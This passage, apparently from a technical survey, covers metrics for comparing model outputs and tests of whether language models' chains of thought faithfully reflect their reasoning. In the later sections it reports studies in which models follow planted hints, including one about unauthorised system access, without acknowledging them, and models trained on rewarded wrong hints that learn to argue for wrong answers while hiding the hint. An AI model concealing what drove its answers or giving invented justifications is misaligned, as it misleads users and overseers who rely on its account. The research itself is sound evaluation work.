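Word-overlap measures give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes the share of the new text's word sequences that also occur in the original. It does this for each sequence length from one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score of texts that are too short. ROUGE, which comes from automatic summarisation, mainly computes the share of the original's words or word sequences that occur in the new text. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

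The swap shares all six words of the original reply, while the paraphrase shares two, the drug names. The BLEU scores below count only one- and two-word sequences, because neither reply shares a three-word sequence with the original and full BLEU would be zero for both.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, up to two words | 0 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE, single words | 0.33 | 1.00 |
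| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The swap scores well above the paraphrase on all three overlap measures, so no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the swap.

### Comparing embeddings

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one embedding, and texts about similar things get similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

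The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The paraphrase has a fair chance of a high score because the encoder does not depend on matching words, but the swap is the difficult case.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured this difficulty in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They study how to estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how far they agree, which requires the same comparison as a removal test. They took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace only the key fact in each, for example changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The average cosine similarity between the true and false versions was 0.91. Embeddings from inside a language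 model did little better, averaging 0.87 for pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital".

Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder for this purpose. Each training example had two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question, each with the question attached. Training raised the similarity between the correct answers and lowered their similarity to the incorrect one. For pairs like the Darwin and Wallace one, the average similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The encoder also gave a similarity of 0.980 to two differently worded sentences that wrongly named Madrid as the capital of France, so it does not just recognise true statements. But the training data and the test pairs both came from short factual questions with one decisive fact. Two pages of medical advice may agree on nine facts and contradict each other on a tenth, and it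 is unclear what similarity they should have.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers call the last case neutral. *SePer* (2025) gives the usual definition of semantic equivalence in these terms:

$$x \equiv y \quad \text{if} \quad x \vdash y \ \text{ and } \ y \vdash x$$

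The symbol $\vdash$ means "entails", which in practice means that the model's entailment score exceeds a chosen threshold. The original reply and the paraphrase entail each other if "she" is Maria, while the swap contradicts the original. This measure therefore classifies both replies correctly if the entailment model works well.

Its best-known use is semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, the researcher samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. In the version that simply counts replies, with $p_k$ as the share of replies in group $k$, this is

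$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If nine of ten replies advise azithromycin and one advises amoxicillin, the entropy is 0.33, no matter how much the wording varies. Grouping replies by meaning also helps in removal tests. If deleting the allergy sentence shrinks the azithromycin group from nine replies to two, the group's share of replies falls by 0.7. This measure of the effect depends less on chance than a comparison of two single replies.

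Extra detail can put two replies with the same advice into different groups. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so Maria should take azithromycin instead" implies the original reply, but the original does not imply it because it does not mention what amoxicillin is. Entailment holds in only one direction, so the replies are grouped separately. If this splits the nine replies into groups of five and four, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.94 although the advice has not changed. Hoche and colleagues found an average entailment-based similarity of only 0.29 for pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital city of France. For full sentences paired with a bare name, it was 0.27.

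They chose those pairs to expose the weakness, so the averages are not typical error rates. Automatic methods do better in comparisons with human judgement. *SePer* reports that an entailment model matched people's judgements of equivalence much better than word matching did, and almost as well as GPT-4. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human annotator's, using several agreement scores on which 1 is perfect. A language model scored 0.71 to 0.86, an entailment model 0.61 to 0.89 and an embedding method 0.60 to 0.88. The choice among these three may therefore matter less on ordinary sets of replies than the hard cases suggest. But removal tests produce many hard cases, because a shortened prompt often leads to a shorter reply or one that differs in a single fact.

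Grouping also assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee this, because it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. A series of slightly different replies could then be grouped differently depending on which reply the program compares first. They report that this caused no noticeable problem in their data, where most cases were clear-cut.

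### The probability of the original wording

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can avoid comparing two texts by measuring how probable the original reply is under the shortened prompt, as in the deletion tests described earlier. But a model spreads its probability over many ways of saying the same thing, and this measure covers only one of them. Suppose the probabilities for Maria's prompt are as follows.

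| Prompt | Original wording | Azithromycin in other words | Amoxicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Without "Answer briefly" | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Without the allergy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Deleting "Answer briefly" lowers the log probability of the original wording by 2.7, and deleting the allergy lowers it by 1.8, so this measure ranks the instruction about length above the allergy. But the total probability of advising azithromycin stays at 0.90 when the instruction is deleted and falls to 0.20 when the allergy is deleted. The ranking by log probability is right for a user who wants to know why the reply is so short, but wrong for one who asks about the choice of drug.

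Evaluators often average log-probabilities over all tokens, which can hide an important change in a long reply. If the probability of "azithromycin" falls from 0.9 to 0.01, its logarithm falls by 4.5, but the average over a 200-token reply falls by only about 0.02. Giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer might help. Hoche and colleagues derived such weights from their trained encoder and checked them on 232 correct answers. The token with the greatest weight was part of the actual answer in 72% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a token picked at random.

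### Grader models, context and purpose

A grader model can compare the replies directly if the evaluator gives it an instruction such as "Do these two replies recommend the same drug?" This should handle both the paraphrase and the swap, as far as the grader is reliable. The exact instruction matters a great deal. Hoche and colleagues, who used graders to mark answers as correct or incorrect, gave them the question, the answer and a reference answer, and told them to decide only whether the two answers matched, not to judge correctness. Without such a limit, a grader might decide that two replies give the same advice because each recommends a suitable antibiotic.

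Whether two texts should count as equivalent depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose Maria is allergic to penicillin. Neither doxycycline nor azithromycin is a penicillin, so "Give Maria doxycycline" and "Give Maria azithromycin" are equivalent for a hospital that only wants to know whether the model respects allergies, but not for the pharmacist who fills the prescription. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) includes the purpose in its definition of equivalence. For questions and answers, it suggests treating two texts as equivalent if a language model with a given scoring prompt gives them identical scores. If one text has the same score as a second, and the second has the same score as a third, then the first and third also match, so the groups don't depend on the order of comparison. But a careless scoring prompt can group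 very different texts together. If a reply gets 1 for avoiding penicillins and 0 otherwise, then "I can't help with medical questions" gets the same score as the advice to take azithromycin.

Meaning also depends on context. The reply "The first one" would mean azithromycin if the question were "Azithromycin or amoxicillin?", but amoxicillin if the drugs were listed in the opposite order. When Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder without the questions, the uncertainty scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The average fell only from 0.759 to 0.742, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, perhaps because most answers state the relevant fact in full. A removal test changes the context, so the evaluator has to read the original reply with the full prompt and the new reply with the shortened one. Otherwise, "The first one" may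 appear to be the same answer when it is not.

### The scalarizers in MExGen

Attribution methods need these measures too, because most of them work by changing the input and recording a change in the output. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe MExGen, a system developed largely at IBM for explaining summaries and answers based on a supplied text. It deletes sentences first, then phrases or words within the most important sentences. After each deletion, a function that they call a scalarizer turns the output into a number. They compare six:

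| Scalarizer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original output's tokens, given the shortened input |
| Sim | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and original outputs |
| BERT | Similarity of the two outputs after matching their tokens by embedding |
| BART | Probability that a second model, given the new output, would write the original one |
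| SUMM | The same as BART, with a summarisation model as the second model |
| Log NLI | Log-odds that the original output entails the new one |

Only Log Prob needs the probabilities of the model under study. The others work with any chatbot that returns text.

The score depends on the direction in which entailment is tested. Maria's original reply entails "Do not give Maria amoxicillin", so Log NLI as defined in the table would give the shorter reply a high score even though it omits the recommended drug. In an earlier version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) computed entailment in both directions and took the geometric mean. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, so the omission lowers the score.

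The choice of scalarizer changes the explanation as well as its evaluation. Log Prob, the only scalarizer that uses the model's probabilities, often gives high ranks to different parts of the input than the text-based scalarizers do. On news summaries by a small model, the rankings based on Log Prob had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the others, compared with 0.91 between Sim and BERT and 0.95 between BART and SUMM. On questions about short passages, Log Prob's correlations with the others were 0.44 to 0.47, while the text-based scalarizers correlated with one another at 0.77 or more.

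Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked language models to rank the input parts by importance and compared these self-explanations with MExGen's rankings. They deleted the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the tokens, and computed the area under the curve of the resulting change (higher is better). These are the results for the model Granite 3.3, with the LIME-like version of MExGen:

| Summaries | Scalarizer | MExGen | Self-explanation |
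|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news | Log Prob | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM news | BART | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Log Prob | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 11.9 | 8.9 |

MExGen's score is at least twice that of the self-explanations under Log Prob but only about 24% to 34% higher under BART. For the larger model DeepSeek-V3, which the evaluators could test only with BART, the scores on CNN/Daily Mail were 14.1 and 13.5. MExGen also had an advantage in every row because its explanations were built with the same scalarizer used to score them. In a separate comparison, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations generally did best when the same scalarizer was used for both steps. Self-explanations are built without a scalarizer, so they cannot gain from a match.

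### Three measures on the same explanations

The measure changed the size of the lead in MExGen's case, but it changed which method won in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, published in August 2026. Maryam Rezaee and colleagues developed ESCI, an attribution method that picks the prompt sentences responsible for a chosen sentence of the reply. For part of their evaluation, they took biographical facts from the WikiBio dataset, turned each into a separate sentence, such as "The debutyear is 1993", and told a language model to write a biography from these facts alone.

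To test an attribution, they gave the model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones. Let $y_T$ be the chosen sentence of the original reply, $x_S$ the selected prompt sentences and $F$ a measure of how far the chosen sentence survives. Their scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{reply to } x_S,\; y_T)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{reply to } x \setminus x_S,\; y_T)$$

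$$\text{gap} = \text{sufficiency} - \text{comprehensiveness}$$

The names come from ERASER, but these scores measure how much content remains instead of how much is lost, so low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency are good here. Readers need to convert the scores before comparing them with those from other papers. The gap needs no conversion, because it equals ERASER's comprehensiveness minus ERASER's sufficiency whenever both use the same $F$.

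Rezaee and colleagues used three versions of $F$. The first is the entailment score of the new reply for the chosen sentence. The second is the highest cosine similarity between the chosen sentence and any sentence of the new reply. The third, which uses no new reply, is the log-likelihood of the chosen sentence under the shortened prompt, scaled so that an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt gives 1. The table shows the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B. String matching is a simple program that selects prompt sentences sharing names, numbers or similar words with the chosen sentence.

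| Source of the selection | Entailment | Cosine | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The self-explanations are about as good as string matching when measured by entailment, but hardly better than random selection when measured by cosine similarity. String matching is far ahead of every other method when measured by log-likelihood. The results for Gemma 2 9B are just as inconsistent. Its self-explanations had the largest gap of the eight methods by entailment (0.289) but only the sixth largest by cosine similarity (−0.065).

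String matching does well on log-likelihood because it selects the sentences whose words recur in the reply, and a model that has just read those words is more likely to repeat them. Rezaee and colleagues give this explanation and treat entailment as the gold standard. They are right that log-likelihood penalises paraphrases, but their entailment score also has a serious flaw.

An entailment model produces a raw score $z$ for each of its three verdicts. Rezaee and colleagues drop the neutral one and compute

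$$F = \frac{e^{z_{\text{entail}}}}{e^{z_{\text{entail}}} + e^{z_{\text{contradict}}}}$$

Suppose the chosen sentence names a player's first team and the new biography doesn't mention it. The correct verdict is neutral, and the raw scores might be 0 for entailment, 5 for neutral and −2 for contradiction. With all three verdicts, the probability of entailment is 0.007. Without the neutral verdict, $F$ is 0.88, as if the new biography had kept the fact. If the raw scores for entailment and contradiction were swapped, $F$ would be 0.12. The fact is missing in both cases, so $F$ depends on which of two unlikely verdicts has the higher raw score.

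A successful deletion should often produce text with missing content, so the flaw affects the main outcome of the test. A better score would keep all three verdicts and count only entailment as retained content. The evaluator could report contradictions separately, since naming a different team in a biography is a different result from naming no team. It is hard to say how much this would change the entailment column, but the small differences in it, such as 0.066 against 0.060, deserve little weight.

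As with soft deletion, the scores also depend on how much each method selects. The random baseline tends to select few sentences, so a negative gap is likely even if the choice of sentences isn't flawed.

The original replies also contain errors. One sample prompt has 15 facts about the baseball player Craig Paquette, including a birth year of 1969, a debut in 1993 and 99 home runs. The biography Llama wrote gives 1968, 1992 and 379. If the model then receives only the sentence with the birth date and copies it correctly, the new reply contradicts the old one, and a good attribution gets a low sufficiency score. Comparing two replies to the complete prompt would show how often its replies contradict each other when nothing is deleted, but the results table includes no such score.

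### When the model fills gaps from memory

Even a perfect measure of whether two texts mean the same compares only outputs. When the sentences selected by an attribution method were deleted, Llama's entailment scores on WikiBio were still between 0.42 and 0.65, depending on the method. The lack of a neutral verdict may explain some of this. Rezaee and colleagues attribute it to the model's ability to write plausible text from what it learned in training.

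The same could happen with Maria. Suppose the model advises azithromycin in 90% of its replies to the full prompt and still does so in 70% without the allergy sentence, because its training texts often recommended the drug for similar infections. Deleting the sentence then lowers the share by only 0.20, so an attribution that correctly identifies the allergy as the deciding fact can score at most 0.20. An equally good attribution for a less common drug might score 0.80, purely because of what the model learned in training.

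As in the Eiffel Tower example, a small drop does not show that the model ignored the deleted sentence. The model may use the allergy when it is in the prompt, but still recommend azithromycin by default without it. Sufficiency has the same weakness, because if the evaluator keeps only the infection and the question, the model will probably still recommend azithromycin, and a selection that omits the allergy will look nearly sufficient.

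Telling the model to use only the supplied facts is a weak safeguard. The WikiBio prompt included this instruction, and Llama still wrote the wrong birth year even though the prompt contained the right one. The model can also infer deleted information from the rest of the prompt. If the evaluator deletes Paquette's fielding position, the Oakland Athletics and the batting average still show that he played baseball.

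Evaluators can at least measure what the model produces without the facts and rescale the score, as Rezaee and colleagues do for log-likelihood with an empty prompt. If the bare question already leads to azithromycin in 70% of replies, the largest possible drop is 20 percentage points, and deleting the allergy sentence produces that full drop. But if the share is 88%, only 2 points are left to explain, and chance differences between samples will be larger than that.

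Changing a fact can reveal more than deleting it. If the prompt says that Maria is allergic to azithromycin and the advice switches to amoxicillin, the model must have responded to the sentence, even if deleting it makes no difference. This is good evidence that the model can use the allergy when it conflicts with the usual recommendation. The model may still have ignored the sentence in the original prompt, where the allergy and the usual recommendation led to the same drug. With invented people and drugs, the model could rely less on what it memorized in training, but the results would apply to prompts that real users never send.

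## Whether a model's own account of its answer is true

If a user asks a language model why it recommended azithromycin for Maria, the model may reply, "Because she is allergic to penicillin." This reply doesn't rank the prompt's words, so researchers have no ranked words to delete in a removal test. Instead, they change the prompt or the model's reasoning, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the model's account.

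### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these accounts are not explanations of the model at all. The argument has five steps:

1. A request to explain an output starts another run of the same model.
2. That run produces text by predicting one token after another, like any other run.
3. A true explanation of the mechanism would draw on facts about how the model produced the output, such as its training data, its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) or its activations.
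4. The model has no access to those facts while it writes the explanation.
5. The explanation therefore cannot reflect them.

Sarkar calls a model's account of its own answer an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

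The first two steps are correct, but they apply to everything a model writes, including true statements. The third is too narrow. Sarkar counts LIME as a genuine explanation method, yet LIME only records how the output changes with the input, without using parameters or activations. "I chose azithromycin because of the allergy" is also a claim about how the output depends on the input, and an evaluator can check it by changing the allergy. The fourth step is doubtful when the explanation follows in the same conversation, because the model's activations for the question and the answer feed into every token it writes afterwards, although it may not be able to describe them accurately.

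The argument is a good reason not to trust an account merely because the model wrote it, but it does not show that any particular account is false. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that even reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can be faithful. An account can be accurate whatever its origin, so someone has to test it. Sarkar also thinks these texts can be useful for prompting users to think critically, provided the chatbot first states that it cannot explain its own behaviour.

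### Inserting a word that changes the answer

If adding a word to the input changes the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should presumably mention that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), using small models trained to give both a label and an explanation. One task was to judge whether a description entails a second sentence.

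In one example, the description is of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second sentence is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered "contradiction" and gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation was still about height.

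The scoring rule is

$$\text{if } W \cap^s \hat{e}' = \varnothing, \text{ the explanation is unfaithful}$$

where $W$ is the set of inserted words and $\hat{e}'$ is the explanation of the new answer. The symbol $\cap^s$ stands for their overlap in meaning, and $\varnothing$ means that there is none. A second model proposes the insertions, trying four candidates at each of four positions. For one of the models under test, it found an insertion that changed the label for 56.7% of inputs. In 46.1% of those cases the explanation left out the inserted word, which makes 26.2% of all inputs.

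On a set of commonsense questions, the highest such total was 46.4%, which rose to 59.0% when the researchers also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The total therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the evaluator searches, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 random insertions per input, so its figures are not comparable with theirs.

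The rule is about meaning, but the program that applies it only looks for the inserted words. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, so this shortcut was safe for their models. A newer model might well write "navy" or "the colours don't match", which word matching would miss, yet the 2025 study still relied on it. Word matching can also pass an explanation that should fail. "A person in a blue suit need not be tall" would pass because it contains "blue", even though the reason it gives is height.

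Even a perfect comparison of meanings would not settle every case. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word can direct the model to another part of the input. If inserting "blue" makes the model use the fact that the man's suit is black, then "The man's suit is black" is a fairly good account of the contradiction, but it fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue". They assume such cases are rare and hold that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

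### Planting a hint

Hint tests apply the same idea to chain of thought. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the evaluator checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

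If 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted answer and 50 of those 200 transcripts acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 800 transcripts are not counted, so if a model rarely follows hints, the evaluator has few transcripts to measure.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a study of this kind on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, made-up data about the question that contained the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the more troubling kinds of hint, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

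The transcripts that didn't mention the hint were, on average, considerably longer than those that did, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, hoping that if it relied more on its reasoning, the reasoning would become more faithful. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

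In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. Anthropic points out that all these questions were multiple-choice and none was hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might be unable to use a hint without writing about it.

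*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and only wrong hints. Wrong hints make a switch easier to interpret, because a model that switches to a correct answer may have solved the question on its second attempt, in which case it has nothing to acknowledge. With text hints, the models switched their answers to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

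Both studies tested DeepSeek R1, whose acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. The difference is not evidence that R1 became more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the studies used different criteria for acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

The rate also depends on which text the evaluator reads. In a rougher keyword comparison, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but part of the gap may arise because final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete account than an auditor who also reads the reasoning.

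### What counts as acknowledging a hint

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 transcripts for faithfulness in three ways. Matching them against 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also read the transcripts that matched no pattern, the rate rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

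The differences were much larger for some hints than for others:

| Content of the hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

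The models' ranking also changed with the scorer. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 when scored by the patterns and panel but seventh when scored by Claude.

Many of the disagreements involve transcripts like this invented one. A model is asked which of four salts dissolves best and, without a hint, answers C. When the evaluator adds that a professor favours B, the model writes: "The professor prefers B. I'll check this for myself. Salt B has the weakest bonds, so it should dissolve best. The answer is B."

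Pattern matching finds "the professor" and classifies the transcript as faithful. Young reports that Claude typically took such a passage to mean that the model had worked out the answer independently, so it marked the hint as not acknowledged. But if the model did work out the answer independently, its account is true and "unfaithful" is the wrong label. If the hint caused the switch from C to B, the model's account of an independent check is misleading, and "unfaithful" is right for a reason Claude did not give.

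The wording doesn't show which of these happened, but more runs can help. If the model answers B in none of 20 runs without the hint and in 18 of 20 with it, its claim to have checked the answer independently is hard to believe. If it answers B in nine of the 20 runs without the hint, the transcript may well be accurate. One run with the hint and one without are not enough to distinguish these cases.

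Paraphrased acknowledgements cause the opposite problem. In one example from Young, the data attached to a question contains a hint, and the model's reasoning mentions the "expected format". None of the patterns match this phrase, but Claude counted it as a reference to the hint. That may be generous, because a model could use the same words about an ordinary exam question.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also used a grader model to find acknowledgements. It agreed with their labels in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Suppose 16 of 100 transcripts acknowledge the hint, and the grader marks 14, five of them correctly. It makes nine false reports and misses 11 acknowledgements, but it is still right about the other 80 transcripts. When acknowledgements are rare,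 a grader can agree with most of the labels by nearly always answering no.

### Omission and falsehood

A hint test gives the same score to an account that is true but incomplete as to one that is false. Suppose the model's reasoning about the salts is only "Salt B has the weakest bonds, so the answer is B," with no mention of the professor's hint. The hint may have led the model to consider the bonds, which then settled the answer. In that case, the account is true but incomplete. But if the hint alone settled the answer and the sentence about bonds played no part, the account is false.

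Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have mistaken much incompleteness for unfaithfulness. Every explanation leaves something out, and omitting one influence doesn't make the rest untrue. To look for incompleteness, they sampled 128 replies to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ replies would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

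Here $n$ is the number of replies that switched to the hinted answer, $c is the number of those that mention the hint, and the brackets count the ways of choosing $k$ replies from a set. For the small model Gemma 3 4B and a professor's hint, the result was close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. It stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models, and it hardly rose when the hints were in attached data or were black squares next to an option.

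This is weak evidence of incompleteness. If 12 of 100 replies mention the hint, faithful@16 is already 0.89, even though a user who reads one reply has an 88% chance of seeing no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava respond to the charge of cherry-picking replies by citing the flat curves for the other hints. They argue that if mentions were random, the curves should rise similarly for every kind of hint. But a low rate of mention would also produce a flat curve, since a hint that the model mentions in one reply out of 500 would reach only about 0.03 at $k = 16$.

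Their other experiment is more informative. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that follows it. They mixed these parts and measured $p_h$, the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

Both effects are averages over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning the hint produced. Adding only the hint raises the probability to 0.25, and adding only the reasoning raises it to 0.45. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so more of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning.

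With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The reasoning evidently influenced the answers, but it can do that without giving a true account of where they came from. If a hint leads a model to invent an argument for B, and that argument then makes B more likely, the indirect effect will be large even though the argument leaves out the hint.

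### Reversed questions

Because planted hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. The researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one question in each pair. The full set had 4,834 pairs about properties such as the location of places and the release dates of films.

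Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and "no" again when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Its explanation for the first answer was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Its explanation for the second was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation looks acceptable by itself, but the model cannot have applied one consistent rule to both questions. In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

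Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model's answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with more errors was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

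Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on questions about book lengths. In ten runs of each question, it always answers "Is book A longer?" correctly but wrongly answers "yes" to "Is book B longer?" seven times. Its accuracy on the two questions differs by 70 percentage points and its errors are all in the direction it leans, so the pair counts.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
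| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking enabled | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It does not conflict with the 25% from Anthropic's hint study, because hint studies count only answers that a known influence has changed, while this figure is a share of all pairs, most of which the models answered consistently. The figure also misses any hidden influence too weak to produce contradictory answers.

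Judging meaning is easier here because the scorer only has to decide whether each reply supports "yes" or "no". Making sure that the questions are true opposites is harder, so Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous pairs. They also consider whether the contradictions arise because a different word order leads the model to recall different facts, in which case the reasoning could be an accurate account of inconsistent recall. However, they found signs of the leaning in the models' activations before the reasoning began, though they describe the evidence on cause and effect as preliminary.

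### Damaging the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues left the question alone and changed the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and made four kinds of change:

- Truncation: cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and ask for an answer.
- Added mistake: replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.
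- Paraphrase: reword the beginning and let the model continue.
- Filler: replace all the reasoning with dots.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and chose the correct option, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on the written reasoning.

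For truncation and added mistakes, the score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened. A higher score means the answer depends more on the reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
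| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Filler did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that the model had not hidden useful information in its choice of words.

An unchanged answer has two possible readings. The model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read the mistake and recovered from it. Suppose the reasoning about Mia's apples begins "Mia had 12 apples. She gave 4 to Tom", and the evaluator changes the 4 to a 5. The model might continue in any of these ways:

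| Continuation | Final answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "So she has 7 left." | 7 | The model used the altered text |
| "But the question says 4, so she has 8 left." | 8 | It noticed the mistake and recovered |
| "So she has 7 left." | 8 | The answer did not come from the written reasoning |
| "So she has 8 left." | 8 | Unclear |

A score based on the final answer is the same for the last three rows, although the second shows a model reading its own reasoning carefully. Evaluators can separate some of these cases by reading the continuation. The last row remains ambiguous because the model may have corrected the number without comment or may never have used the sentence. As Young notes, Evelyn Yee and colleagues found in 2024 that faithful and unfaithful recovery from errors involve different mechanisms, so combining them in one score loses information.

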